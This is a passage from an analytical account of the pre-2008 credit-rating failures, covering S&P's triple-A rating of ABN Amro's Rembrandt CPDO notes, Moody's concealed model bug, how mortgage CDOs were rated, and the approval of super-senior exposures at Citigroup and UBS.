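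S&P first assumed a volatility of 35 percent. With that figure and ABN Amro's other inputs, the CPDO failed. The bank pressed S&P to use the bank's own figures, and told it in five written communications that actual volatility had averaged 15 percent. The correct figure was 28 or 29 percent, and Jagot could not establish how the bank had arrived at 15. S&P believed the bank and never calculated the figure itself, although it could easily have done so.

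The rating committee objected to a long-term average of 100, which was about double what the indices had ever averaged. It asked for a test closer to current conditions, with both low spreads and low volatility. The committee was right that spreads were low, but the figure for low volatility came from the seller, ABN Amro, and was wrong. The bank had asked for 25 percent and got 15, because the committee wanted realistic conditions and relied on the bank to describe them.

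The committee then had to decide how long spreads would stay low. For every year that spreads are at 40 instead of 80, a CPDO at full leverage receives less in fees, by about 6 percent of its principal. The CPDO passed with one year at 40 and nine at 80, but failed with two years at 40. S&P knew this and chose one year. Jagot found no rational basis for the choice except that it produced a triple-A rating.

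S&P also accepted a 7 percent "roll-down benefit". Every six months the CPDO closed its contracts and opened new ones, and it usually gained a little because protection for a shorter period costs less. But if some companies in an index had been downgraded, the old contracts would cost more to close, and S&P made no allowance for that. Without this benefit, the notes would have been rated below investment grade. When potential investors asked whether S&P had considered downgrades, ABN Amro decided not to raise the matter with the agency, for fear of opening "a can of worms".

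One witness called the CPDO "grotesquely complicated", and Jagot agreed. In *On rating Rembrandts*, the finance professor J. R. Varma admires how well the judge, with the help of expert witnesses, came to understand it, in a judgment of almost 1,500 pages. No committee has that much time, but the most important mistake was simple. It concerned the volatility of the two indices, which anyone with their history could have calculated. Jagot was satisfied that without this error S&P could not reasonably have given the rating. The committee could have understood this part even if it could not understand the whole product.

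### Approving a copy

ABN Amro then sold the same design in Australian dollars. S&P modelled the first Australian version, Rembrandt 2006-2, in early August 2006, with a starting spread of 36 basis points. By the time it assigned the rating on 5 September, the actual spread had fallen to 31.85. At that level the notes failed the test even with every other generous assumption kept. ABN Amro thought the rating would be "borderline" at 35 and did not tell S&P that the spread had fallen. S&P did not yet understand how much the starting spread mattered, although the modelling the bank had given it at the outset showed this.

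S&P knew much more when it rated Rembrandt 2006-3, the version that the councils bought. By 10 October its staff had realised that a standard CPDO could not be triple-A with spreads at about 32, and had decided to raise the volatility assumption from 15 to 25 percent. By 12 October ABN Amro had calculated the true volatility as 29 percent, but it still described the new notes as a carbon copy of the old ones. On 31 October, with the spread at 29.4, S&P treated them as a copy, did no modelling, and rated them triple-A. Correcting either the volatility or the starting spread would have prevented a triple-A rating.

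A senior analyst at S&P who had worked on the CPDO rating complained of "analytical bs at its worst" and wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model". A second analyst, in New York, thought that ABN Amro had "simply bulldozed" the rating through while S&P's own model was unfinished. The second analyst suggested that S&P could keep its old assumptions for existing deals and change them for future ones. S&P in effect did this, and it treated a set of notes it had not yet rated as an existing deal.

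In the summer of 2006, S&P's committee approved a product it had misunderstood. In October, the agency approved it again after its staff had found the mistakes. A file containing only the two ratings would show no difference between them. Ignorance can explain the first approval, but by the second, better understanding was not enough without someone willing to stop a deal.

### Buyers, losses and liability

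The councils bought through Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a firm that had long taken deposits from councils. Sellers of CDOs had been taking that business, so LGFS wanted a highly rated product with a good return to compete with them. It bought A$45 million of Rembrandt 2006-3 and sold about A$16 million to the 13 councils. LGFS did not understand the notes well either. It had already put A$10 million of an insurer's money into Rembrandt 2006-2 without realising that the notes were derivatives, which were prohibited under the investment policy LGFS had written for the insurer.

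When the credit crisis began in 2007, spreads rose and stayed high. Gordy and Willemann traced what happened to a hypothetical CPDO much like the first one. Its net asset value peaked at 107.5 percent of the investment in June 2007, fell to 14 in March 2008, recovered to 83 by early May, and reached the cash-out level of 10 that November. S&P left the Rembrandt notes at triple-A until February 2008, when it cut them to BBB+. By then they were worth less than 40 percent of their face value. LGFS's own rules barred it from keeping notes with that rating, so it sold them to its parent company at a loss of almost A$16 million. The councils kept theirs until the notes cashed out in October 2008.

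Jagot held all three firms liable. By rating the notes triple-A, S&P told investors that it considered the notes' capacity to pay "extremely strong" and that it had reasonable grounds for this opinion. Both statements were false, and S&P knew they were. ABN Amro knew of nearly all the flaws in the rating and used it to sell the notes anyway. LGFS misled the councils and failed to disclose its own conflict of interest. Each firm was to bear a third of the councils' losses, which came to about A$15.8 million. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 6)*, Jagot (2013) made the largest award, A$2.8 million, to Parkes Shire Council.

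The defendants blamed the financial crisis, but Jagot rejected it as the "real, essential or effective" cause of the losses, in a passage of the full judgment that North Coast Voices' *In which Standard & Poors, ABN Amro and Local Government Financial Services* (2012) reproduces. A CPDO could always fail if spreads rose and did not fall again, so the crisis only exposed a risk that the notes already carried. The triple-A rating had also been decisive for every council. That settles legal responsibility, but it is less clear what the councils would have done otherwise. Sellers were also pitching CDOs to them, and some councils might have lost their money on a CDO instead.

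In 2012, S&P rejected "any suggestion our opinions were inappropriate", according to IR Magazine's *Australian court rules S&P liable*. By the time of its appeal, it accepted that the rating was flawed and argued mainly that it owed investors no duty of care. In June 2014, three appeal judges disagreed. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) quotes their conclusion that the rating was "unreasonable, unjustified and misleading". According to Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment finding financial institution reseller and ratings*, they also changed the earlier ruling in the councils' favor by making each defendant liable for the councils' whole loss instead of a third of it, so a council could collect everything from any firm that could pay.

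Both courts refused to reduce the damages for any carelessness by the councils. The appeal judges said the councils' officers "could never have asked the right questions" (quoted in Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*). The lawyers Clarke and Edwards (2014), in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, doubt that an English court would be so forgiving. They argue that an investor who can't assess the risk of default should hire someone who can, or buy something else. This is a fair point about LGFS, whose business was selecting investments. It is weaker against a rural council, which had in a sense already hired LGFS as its adviser, formally in the case of two councils and through years of dealings for the rest.

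### The error in Moody's model

Moody's also rated CPDOs, using its own model. According to SEC (2010), a report of investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a Moody's analyst in New York found a coding error in that model in January 2007. The analyst was trying to explain why an investment bank's model gave different results for the same deal. The error had raised the Moody's model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, the small steps on the rating scale, for notes with a face value of just under $1 billion from eleven CPDO issuers.

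Moody's corrected the code on 12 February and left the ratings unchanged. While the European rating committee was considering what to do, one member wrote to its chair about the risk to the agency's reputation. The member preferred to minimize the effect on ratings rather than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". On 27 April the committee, made up of senior staff, voted against any downgrade. The notes were performing well, so the members saw no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. They also considered the harm to investors who had relied on the ratings, and did not want to validate a competitor's criticism. Moody's own rules required committees to consider only analytical factors.

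In June 2007 Moody's applied to register with the SEC as a rating agency, and an executive vice president certified that the application described the company's procedures accurately. The certification was wrong because of what the European committee had done. The executive did not know about this, and even a careful reading of the application would not have revealed it.

The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008 and gave market conditions as the reason. The *Financial Times* obtained internal documents and revealed the error that May. Moody's then investigated, and dismissed a group managing director and two team managing directors. The SEC's staff had recommended a civil case against the agency, according to Fortune's *SEC drops Moody's fraud case* (2010). The Commission decided against a fraud case because the committee had met in Europe and the notes were sold there, which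 left its jurisdiction in doubt. It published the report as a warning instead.

Comparing two independent models exposed the bug within months, and the analyst understood it well enough to measure its effect. But the committee was free to ignore the result, and nobody outside the agency could see that it had done so.

The bug also did less damage than it seems. Gordy and Willemann tried several plausible corrections to the Moody's model, and in 20 million simulated histories none of them produced the combination of high spreads seen by November 2007. That month, a CPDO tied to financial companies became the first to default. Moody's had rated it triple-A in March 2007, after fixing the code.

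S&P's model had the same weakness. With volatility at the corrected 25 percent, Gordy and Willemann simulated ten million one-year histories starting in March 2007, when the average spread was 31.6. The highest spread in any of them was 102, but the actual spread reached 144.5 within the year. Similar spreads had occurred in 2002, but the two indices only began trading in 2003 and 2004, so even an honest calculation of their volatility rested on a short and mostly calm period. Entering the right figure would have denied the notes a triple-A rating and so protected the councils, but S&P would still have had a model that did not measure the risk properly.

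### How typical the case was

Jagot could date S&P's discovery of its mistakes to within a few weeks because lawyers can force a firm to hand over its messages, and witnesses must answer questions about them. But the judgment does not establish why ABN Amro said 15 percent, or how S&P realised that the figure was too low.

A trial is also a poor guide to how often such things happen, because the cases that reach judgment are unusual. A litigation funder paid for the suit by 12 of the councils, and funders choose cases they expect to win. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) describes the result as probably the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct. Becker's *Dutch counsel confident of success as S&P faces new CPDO case* reports that the agencies had defeated dozens of suits elsewhere, mostly in the United States,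 by arguing that a rating is only an opinion. Those wins don't show that the ratings were sound, because a court that accepts this defense may never need to examine how the agency reached its opinion.

The CPDO was a new and extreme product, with a total market of only a few billion dollars. Moody's conduct makes it less likely that S&P was an exception, but both agencies were rating the same design in the same months. Two other agencies objected to the triple-A rating. In April 2007 Fitch wrote that first-generation CPDOs did not deserve even a double-A rating. DBRS, a smaller agency, said that reasonable models could support triple-A or BBB equally well. Neither had rated the first CPDOs, so they had no fee to protect and some reason to criticize their rivals, but their reports still show that specialists could see the problem before the losses came. Mortgage CDOs were a much larger market,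 and finding out whether their ratings came about in the same way would take evidence from many rating committees.

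## What official inquiries found about the rating of mortgage CDOs

Two official inquiries later gathered evidence about how rating agencies rated mortgage CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission questioned people who had run the rating process at Moody's. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed hundreds of thousands of documents from Moody's and S&P for its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (Levin and Coburn, April 2011). The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011) drew on 87 interviews, some of them with rating-agency staff. Moody's and S&P each rated between 85 and 95 percent of all CDOs, so evidence about these two firms covers most of the market.

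### How Moody's turned mortgage ratings into a CDO rating

Gary Witt, a statistician, joined Moody's CDO group in 2000 and was one of its managing directors from March 2004 to September 2005. *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010) explains that the CDO analysts started from the ratings Moody's had already given the securities in the pool and used standard tables to convert each rating into a default probability, which was about 5 percent for a BBB security. *The CDO Machine* points out that because the analysts never looked at the underlying loans, any mistake by Moody's mortgage group carried over into the CDO's rating.

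The analysts then replaced the real pool with a smaller imaginary one, whose securities defaulted independently. The diversity score was the number of securities in this imaginary pool. Witt gives the example of a CDO with $100 million of BBB bonds and a senior tranche of $70 million. If the diversity score is 10, the model has ten bonds of $10 million, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The senior tranche loses money only if at least four of them default. The chance of that is about 0.1 percent, which would earn a rating two steps below triple-A. If the same real bonds are given a score of 20, at least seven of the 20 imaginary bonds must default, and the chance falls to about one in 30,000, which is clearly triple-A.

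The score depended on assumed correlations between defaults. In a large pool where every pair of securities has the same correlation, the score can't exceed 1 divided by that correlation. Moody's assumed a correlation of 14 percent between two securities made from subprime or similar loans, so a CDO that held only these could score no more than about 7, however many it bought. But Moody's assumed only 3 percent between a subprime security and a prime one (made from loans to borrowers with good credit), and zero between home loans and commercial mortgages. A CDO split evenly between prime and subprime securities would have an average correlation of 8.5 percent and could score almost 12.

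Moody's had very little data behind these numbers because few such securities had ever defaulted. Witt told the Commission that the agency "made them up" by asking analysts in each group how closely related they thought the various types of security were. In his written testimony, he called the results educated guesses. Moody's had acknowledged in a 2000 method paper that the numbers were based on prior views rather than data on defaults.

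Guessing did less harm when CDOs held more varied assets. Around 2000, a typical CDO had about a third of its money in home-loan securities and the rest in assets such as commercial mortgages, credit card debt and aircraft leases. Several of these other assets then did badly, and CDOs moved further into home-loan securities. The average diversity score of the CDOs that bought middle tranches fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004. When Witt took over, his biggest fear was that the model could not handle this change.

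### The 2005 revision and the study that Moody's did not carry out

Witt wrote a new model on evenings and weekends that explicitly included correlation, and Moody's published it in August 2004. But Moody's approved it for mortgage CDOs only when the diversity score was below ten, which was rare. The old model stayed in use until June 2005, when Moody's adopted new correlations and a more widely known method related to Vasicek's.

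The new correlations were based on data, but from years when house prices were rising, few borrowers fell behind, and unconventional mortgages were rare. Analysts then raised the figures for securities that shared a region or loan servicer, and made other technical choices that lowered them. For securities issued a year apart, the correlation was 27 percent between two subprime securities but only 4 percent between a subprime and a prime one. A large pool spread evenly over prime, midprime and subprime securities would have had an average correlation of about 11 percent, although a national fall in house prices would hurt all three types.

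The new method was stricter than the old one in at least one case, so the revision did not simply relax standards. Witt compared the two methods on a CDO tranche backed by a pool of middle tranches, with a cushion of 21 percent below it. The old method gave an expected loss of 0.0050 percent and the new one 0.0113 percent. About three more percentage points of cushion would have closed that gap, but Hull's calculations imply that these CDOs needed tens of points more unless their mortgage pools were almost independent.

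Witt accepts that the correlations should have been higher, but says that Moody's would have struggled to justify higher ones in 2005. Past data did not support them. Neither did market prices, as the extra interest that investors demanded on triple-A mortgage CDOs had fallen from more than 60 basis points in 2003 to less than 30. But market prices were a poor check on Moody's because they already reflected the agencies' opinions. MacKenzie found that investors commonly judged a security by comparing its interest rate with those of others that had the same rating.

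Witt also proposed taking a few CDOs apart to check whether the assumptions behind their triple-A ratings were consistent with those behind triple-A mortgage securities. His superiors approved the study, but a contractual disagreement prevented him from buying the software. He told the Commission, "We had to be looking for a problem. And we weren't looking."

### Separate groups for mortgages and CDOs

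MacKenzie traces much of the failure to how the agencies divided the work. When a CDO held company bonds, one department rated the companies and the CDO group rated the CDO itself. The agencies kept this arrangement when CDOs began to buy mortgage securities, and so counted the benefit of diversification twice. The mortgage group gave credit for spreading a pool's loans across the country, and the CDO group gave credit again for combining many such pools.

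S&P's mortgage group had a test that could have exposed the problem. To earn a triple-A rating, a tranche had to survive default rates based on the Great Depression, which might mean 40 percent of the loans in a risky subprime pool defaulting. MacKenzie points out that if someone had applied this test to all the loans beneath a CDO at once, most of the BBB tranches it held would have stopped paying, and the CDO could not have had large triple-A tranches. But the CDO group used its own model, with the assumed correlation of 0.3.

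S&P had borrowed that 0.3 from its model of company debt, where it was the correlation between two firms in the same industry. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said S&P had chosen the original figure partly so that the new model would give results similar to those of an older procedure. Using 0.3 for mortgages seemed cautious, because an S&P study of losses between 1995 and 2002 had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between mortgage pools.

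Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one of the agencies ran the experiment that found a correlation of about 0.8. They applied Vasicek's model to the mortgages themselves, chose a correlation between loans that matched the usual ratings, and counted how often BBB tranches from different pools defaulted together. In a large pool like the one in Witt's example, increasing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the senior tranche's chance of loss from about 1.4 percent to 5.7 percent, slightly more than the chance that a single BBB security defaults. The specialists knew their method was crude, were not responsible for mortgage CDOs at the time, and never wrote up the result.

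Some CDOs resembled mortgage CDOs but bought tranches of other CDOs that held company debt. One group was responsible for rating both layers, and it merged the underlying pools and analyzed them together. The resulting ratings left less profit for the banks, and the market stayed relatively small. The agencies earned fees on these deals too, so MacKenzie concludes that the division of labor mattered as well as the money. However, there are far fewer companies than mortgages, which made merging the pools much easier, and MacKenzie's interviewees considered doing so impractical for mortgage CDOs.

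### Workload, fees and customers

Witt's group in New York had about 80 analysts, and its deal volume was growing by 50 percent a year. At that rate, volume rose by more than 80 percent during his 18 months as a managing director. He had 15 to 20 people reporting to him and no research staff, and he spent much of his time on banks' complaints and requests. Banks also hired away many of his best analysts. He could not recall ever having money for a counteroffer, so the group hired junior people, trained them, and often lost them to the banks too.

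Witt once lost an experienced candidate because his boss would not pay an extra $20,000 a year, although Moody's charged up to $500,000 to rate one standard CDO. He didn't believe then that the ratings were wrong, but he thought Moody's was spending far too little on getting them right.

Banks could also influence who reviewed their deals. Michalek, the Moody's lawyer who read contracts carefully, told the Senate subcommittee that Brian Clarkson, who ran the structured finance department, had met with him, asked for reasons not to fire him, and made it plain that more complaints from customers would probably end his career there. In late 2004 or early 2005, Goldman Sachs asked Witt to keep Michalek off its CDOs for a year. Witt agreed, partly to protect Michalek's job, and this removed from Goldman's deals one of the people at Moody's best able to understand them. Witt had found the documents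 for some of Citigroup's CDOs "impenetrable" and had depended on Michalek to work through them.

Issuers could take their business to another agency, so an agency with stricter standards risked losing revenue. Witt recalls that when Moody's tightened its standards for commercial mortgage securities at the beginning of the crisis, its share of that market fell from 75 to 25 percent. He cites this as evidence that management would give up revenue to get a rating right, but it also gave managers of the CDO group good reason to fear tightening their own standards. Eric Kolchinsky, who later took over Witt's job, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that managers understood, without anyone saying so, that they could lose their jobs if they lost market share.

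### What staff wrote at the time

The Senate report quotes many alarmed messages from inside S&P. In September 2006, one employee wrote that fraud and the appetite for new products were leading lenders to make loans "that shouldn't be made". A colleague replied that the head of the group that monitored existing ratings was seeing losses of around 50 percent on individual loans. The colleague wanted to publish the data but thought it might be "too much of a powder keg". A month later, a director predicted that "things are going to get mighty ugly next year!"

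These messages show that people at S&P knew the loans were bad. They are weaker evidence of what the committees that voted on CDOs knew, because several of the writers worked in a group that evaluated the companies collecting mortgage payments. A CDO analyst who took the mortgage ratings as given had no need to talk to that group. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that communication between the mortgage and CDO groups at their agency was very poor.

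In other messages, from 2004, S&P managers arranged to discuss changing the criteria for rating CDOs of real estate assets because of an "ongoing threat of losing deals". This is damaging, though Witt's account of what appears to be the same exchange indicates that it was about commercial property, not subprime mortgages. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, the managing directors of its CDO group received an email asking why market share had slipped from more than 98 percent to 94 percent.

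The subcommittee also criticized both agencies for improving their models without running the new versions on securities they had already rated. Old ratings therefore stayed in place even where the new models might not have supported them, much as S&P had kept its old assumptions for existing CPDOs. One reason for such reluctance, according to Witt, is that when an agency publishes its method, everyone can see what a change would do to its existing ratings.

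Moody's could act quickly when the right person heard about a problem. In September 2007, Kolchinsky learned from a senior mortgage analyst that large downgrades of mortgage securities were coming. He feared that his supervisor would make him keep rating CDOs that Moody's would have to downgrade at once. Witt, who by then worked elsewhere in the agency, passed the warning to the head of credit policy, who immediately required new CDO ratings to account for the coming downgrades. Moody's transferred Kolchinsky to another subsidiary a few weeks later, and Witt says he never learned the full story behind the move.

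### The downgrades

Moody's gave triple-A ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of them, according to figures from the Commission's chairman in ThinkAdvisor's *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing* (2010). It also downgraded almost 1,500 CDO securities in the last three months of 2007. A downgrade is not a default, however. MacKenzie compares the default rates that S&P's CDO model assumed in June 2006 with the actual rates, as of July 2009, for subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

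| Original rating | Assumed to default within three years | Defaulted by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

Very few of the triple-A mortgage securities had defaulted by then, despite the downgrades. The BBB tranches, which were pooled to make many CDOs, defaulted at more than 100 times the assumed rate. This fits Hull and White's conclusion that the ratings failed mainly at the second round of pooling.

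Mortgage CDOs did worse the later they were issued. By 2009, about 30 percent of those issued in 2005 had suffered an "event of default", which usually means that a CDO's assets have fallen in value below the face value of its top tranches. The share was more than 40 percent for CDOs issued in the first half of 2006, more than 70 percent for the second half, and more than 80 percent for 2007. NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that financial institutions had written down more than half a trillion dollars by early 2009, including over $200 billion from severely downgraded mortgage CDOs.

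Investors had begun to doubt the ratings before the sudden downgrades of July 2007. An index of subprime securities had fallen sharply early that year. In mid-June, Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of CDOs from two failing hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns, and found that it could sell them for only about 20 percent of their face value. The Senate report calls the downgrades perhaps "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2011). They did force some investors to sell, but the earlier events make this claim doubtful.

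### The agencies' defense

Witt argues that Moody's hid nothing. It published its CDO method on its website, and anyone could reproduce a rating from public information. Some outsiders did find the flaw, which lends weight to his argument. Sihan Shu of the hedge fund Paulson & Co. told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the mortgage securities all drew on the same states, so there was "not much diversification in CDOs". The Commission's *The Madness* also describes how Cornwall Capital, a small investment firm, warned the US securities regulator that the agencies were too optimistic. PIMCO, a large fund manager, stopped taking on new CDOs, and one of its managing directors said that the agencies' methods were not strict enough for the new kinds of loans.

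These firms had a strong reason to look, since Paulson was betting against the securities and PIMCO had a reputation to protect. Publishing the method did little for buyers who relied on the ratings and was more useful to the banks. Witt concedes that issuers who know a method will design their deals to fit it.

Witt also argues that almost the whole market missed the housing bubble. The United States had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the Great Depression, and models based on recent data implicitly assumed there would not be one. He believes that the quality of the loans declined over these years but Moody's CDO standards did not. According to the Senate report, however, both Moody's and S&P had been publishing warnings about the mortgage market since 2003, including a September 2005 S&P report on the housing market called "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?"

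Someone could know that house prices were too high without knowing what a fall would do to a CDO. MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it to earn fees. His interviews can't settle the matter, because he could not compel anyone to hand over documents, and the agency staff he met were mostly CDO specialists, who had an interest in describing their mistakes as honest.

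Trades made with a bank's own money are better evidence of what people believed. In late 2006, a group at Morgan Stanley expected the mortgage market to collapse and held $2 billion of protection on BBB mortgage tranches. To cover the fees on that protection, the group sold protection on at least $16 billion of super-senior CDO tranches. Those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranches it expected to fail. MacKenzie can't say whether the traders thought the correlation was low or trusted the triple-A rating. The mortgage market collapsed as they expected, but the CDO trade lost about $9 billion.

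## What the records of Citigroup, UBS and AIG show about approval inside firms

Citigroup, UBS and AIG lost heavily on super-senior tranches, as Morgan Stanley did. Each carried tens of billions of dollars of this risk into 2007, and later inquiries collected enough of their paperwork and testimony to show what their approvers had examined. At each firm, approval depended on a test that the tranches could easily pass.

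### Citigroup's liquidity puts

A CDO usually raised money by selling long-term bonds. In July 2003, Citigroup's CDO desk began instead to fund the top tranche with commercial paper, which is debt due within days or weeks. Money market funds were keen buyers, so the CDO could borrow at low interest, but it had to sell new paper every time the old paper came due. To secure top ratings for the paper, Citigroup's main bank, Citibank, added a promise called a liquidity put. If nobody would buy the new paper, or if buyers demanded an interest rate above a set limit, the bank would fund the tranche itself. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures*, that limit was at most about 0.4 percentage points above the interbank rate.

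Suppose a CDO has $1 billion of 30-day paper outstanding. In an ordinary month, the bank pays nothing and collects a small fee. If investors stop buying the paper, the bank must provide up to $1 billion within 30 days. Investors who stop buying one CDO's paper will probably stop buying other CDOs' paper too, so a bank that has written many puts should expect to pay on all of them at once. By March 2006, Citigroup had arranged at least 17 CDOs on these terms, with about $25 billion of paper.

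The bank's Capital Markets Approval Committee approved the puts as low-risk. According to *The CDO Machine*, the committee considered the credit risk of the CDOs' assets but not the risk that a general market disruption would drive away the buyers of the paper. This omission was strange because such a disruption was what would trigger the puts.

The December 2002 minutes for the earlier Canadian deal suggest how it could happen. Under that contract, Citigroup had to pay only in a market disruption, and not if there had been a default. The committee counted these terms as protection, and as a reason the bank would need little or no capital against the deal. The terms did protect the bank from credit losses, but they left it with the liquidity risk. The minutes dealt with that risk in a follow-up note, which said staff would make sure the credit department's systems captured it.

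Other people at Citigroup did think about the cash. The bank's treasury capped the total value of the puts and allowed one last exception, which brought the total to $25 billion. The desk stopped writing them in early 2006. The Financial Control Group later criticized the price Citigroup had charged, because it ignored the chance that investors would refuse the paper and leave the bank to find $25 billion. An unsigned internal document also pointed to "a potential conflict of interest". The desk's traders earned their pay by completing deals, regardless of later losses, so they had a reason to set a low price for the puts.

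The commercial paper market broke down in the summer of 2007. Citigroup began buying the paper, and by the end of the year it owned all $25 billion.

The desk had also kept making CDOs after it stopped writing puts, and it kept their super-senior tranches because it could sell them only at a loss. By November 2007 it held about $18 billion of these tranches, from 30 CDOs, which brought Citigroup's total super-senior exposure to $43 billion. Eleven of the 30 CDOs had closed that year, the last on 2 August, after the rating agencies' mass downgrades had begun. The legal case study *Citigroup* (2014) reports write-downs of more than $130 billion on all the bank's loans and investments by the end of 2009.

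The committee missed the liquidity risk and misjudged the credit risk, which it had checked. If the paper had been sound, having to buy it would have tied up Citigroup's cash, but the bank would have got the money back later. Citigroup lost money because the CDOs behind the paper were worth far less than it had thought.

### Stress tests that found nothing

Murray Barnes, who had worked in Citigroup's independent risk group, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) in written answers that the bank had run three stress tests, each covering about three months, on its super-senior tranches.

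The first test applied market movements since the late 1990s to the bank's current holdings. The second took the worst three-month movement in each market and assumed they all happened at once. People at the bank considered the second test much harsher, but before September 2007 both would have shown no loss on the super-seniors, because these tranches had no losses in the period the tests covered.

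In the third test, risk managers used their own judgment to imagine an event with a 3 in 10,000 chance. For super-seniors, they assumed that the spread (the extra interest that investors demand) would rise by up to half. Spreads were very small, so even that rise implied a small loss relative to the holding. If the spread on a five-year tranche rises from 20 to 30 basis points, a $1 billion holding loses about $4.5 million. On $43 billion, the loss would be about $190 million. Barnes accepted in hindsight that even this test had relied too much on past experience.

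The bank's growing stock of tranches was a simpler warning that it was overvaluing them. Until the middle of 2007, it valued them at full face value on the grounds that similar new deals were paying similar spreads. Richard Bookstaber, a former head of risk management at Citigroup, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that growing inventory means "you're not pricing it correctly". Anyone who knew that the desk was keeping tranches it could sell only at a loss had reason to doubt their value, even without a model.

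### What Citigroup's executives said they had known

According to HousingWire, Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive from 2003 until November 2007, testified that he had not known how much mortgage risk the investment bank was taking on. He added that being told about $40 billion of triple-A paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention". In written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, he said he had not previously reviewed the approval committee's 2002 memo on the puts. He also said he believed that Citigroup had no tools of its own for judging the mortgage securities inside CDOs and had relied on ratings and other measures, as was usual in the industry.

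Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board and had recommended that the bank take more risk, as long as it managed the risk properly. *Congress's FCIC Nearly Nailed Former Citigroup Executives to the Wall* (Tavakoli, 2010) reports that Rubin told the hearing he had not known of the bank's CDO troubles until the fall of 2007.

Thomas Maheras, who helped run the investment bank, knew about the super-senior tranches, but even in autumn 2007 he believed they were safe, based on what he understood from the bank's experts. Maheras (2010), in *Testimony of Thomas Maheras*, said that he did not focus on CDOs until early 2007 because they brought in less than 2 percent of the investment bank's $27 billion of revenue in 2006. But revenue was a bad guide to the danger, because super-senior tranches pay so little that a business can build up enormous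 holdings of them and still look minor. The $43 billion exposure was more than one and a half times the investment bank's 2006 revenue.

All three men had reasons to claim ignorance. Investors can more easily accuse an executive of deceiving them if the executive knew the truth, and by 2010 the losses were notorious. Five lawyers attended Prince's interview on his behalf, and Citigroup's law firm submitted his written answers. But the Commission's staff warned him that federal law required him to tell the truth, and ignorance is an embarrassing defense for someone whose job was to run the bank.

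Documents from 2007 are better evidence. On 15 October, Citigroup told the public that its subprime exposure was $13 billion. A presentation to the board's audit and risk committee on the same date gave that figure but separately listed another $43 billion, comprising $16 billion of super-senior tranches and $27 billion of puts. Prince believes he attended the meeting, though he did not review the presentation beforehand. He wrote that people saw the super-seniors as "fundamentally different in character" from the subprime holdings that were losing money. The presentation supports him, since it put them in a separate category. However, it also shows that the committee was given the full amount almost three weeks before the bank announced the $43 billion on 4 November.

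Rubin's account is harder to test. At the hearing, the Commission's chairman asked why the collapse of the two Bear Stearns hedge funds in June 2007 had not alarmed Rubin and Prince. The funds' manager also ran three CDOs called Klio, and Citigroup had written puts on all of them, so someone at the bank should have made the connection. But that doesn't show that anyone told Rubin.

Citigroup also had plenty of evidence that mortgages were going bad. Richard Bowen, whose underwriters checked home loans that the bank bought from other lenders, began warning managers in June 2006. Bowen (2010) testified that more than 80 percent of these loans were defective during 2007. New Economic Perspectives' *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015) argues that such testimony refuted the executives' claim that nobody could have expected CDOs to suffer serious losses.

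Bowen's warnings weaken the claim that nobody could have known, but they are little evidence of what these three executives knew. The warnings went through the consumer lending group, while the CDO desk belonged to the investment bank. He emailed Rubin and other senior people on 3 November 2007, the day before the bank announced its exposure. Citigroup's lawyers say the bank had investigated his first complaint in 2006 and dismissed the head of the group responsible. That suggests the bank treated the complaint as a problem with loan purchases and did not consider what it meant for securities made from similar loans.

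Prince had also tried to put someone with the right knowledge in charge of risk. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he said one of his first acts as chief executive was to replace the chief risk officer, who lacked a detailed understanding of the securities business. He chose David Bushnell, a former trader, and made the risk department independent of the businesses it checked. Both changes were sensible remedies for approval without understanding, but the bank's stress tests under Bushnell still showed no risk in the super-seniors.

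Regulators wrote in November 2007 that the size and nature of the CDO exposure had surprised many of Citigroup's senior managers and directors. This supports the executives' claim not to have known, though the regulators had also missed the danger. But in his remark about $40 billion, Prince admitted that even a clear report of the holding would have made no difference to him, because the triple-A label would have satisfied him.

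Formal certification continued after the problems were public. In a letter of 14 February 2008 that also went to Citigroup's auditors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency criticized how the bank valued CDOs. Columbia Journalism Review (2011) points out that eight days later the new chief executive, Vikram Pandit, and the auditor, KPMG, both attested in the annual report that the bank's financial controls worked. Supervisors and auditors apply different tests, so the letter does not prove the certificate false. But someone who saw only the certificate would not have known about the letter.

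### UBS and the positions that vanished from its risk reports

UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. Its largest source of loss was the super-senior tranches that its CDO desk had kept. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a summary of an investigation by UBS's home supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, reports that the bank held about $50 billion of these tranches before the crisis and wrote off about $21.7 billion. That is 43 percent of their face value.

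Two features of UBS's reporting hid these positions. The bank treated super-seniors as neutral for VaR, so adding more of them did not raise the figure, and key internal risk reports therefore left them out. Senior managers also received subprime exposure figures net of hedges, so a position the bank considered fully hedged did not appear.

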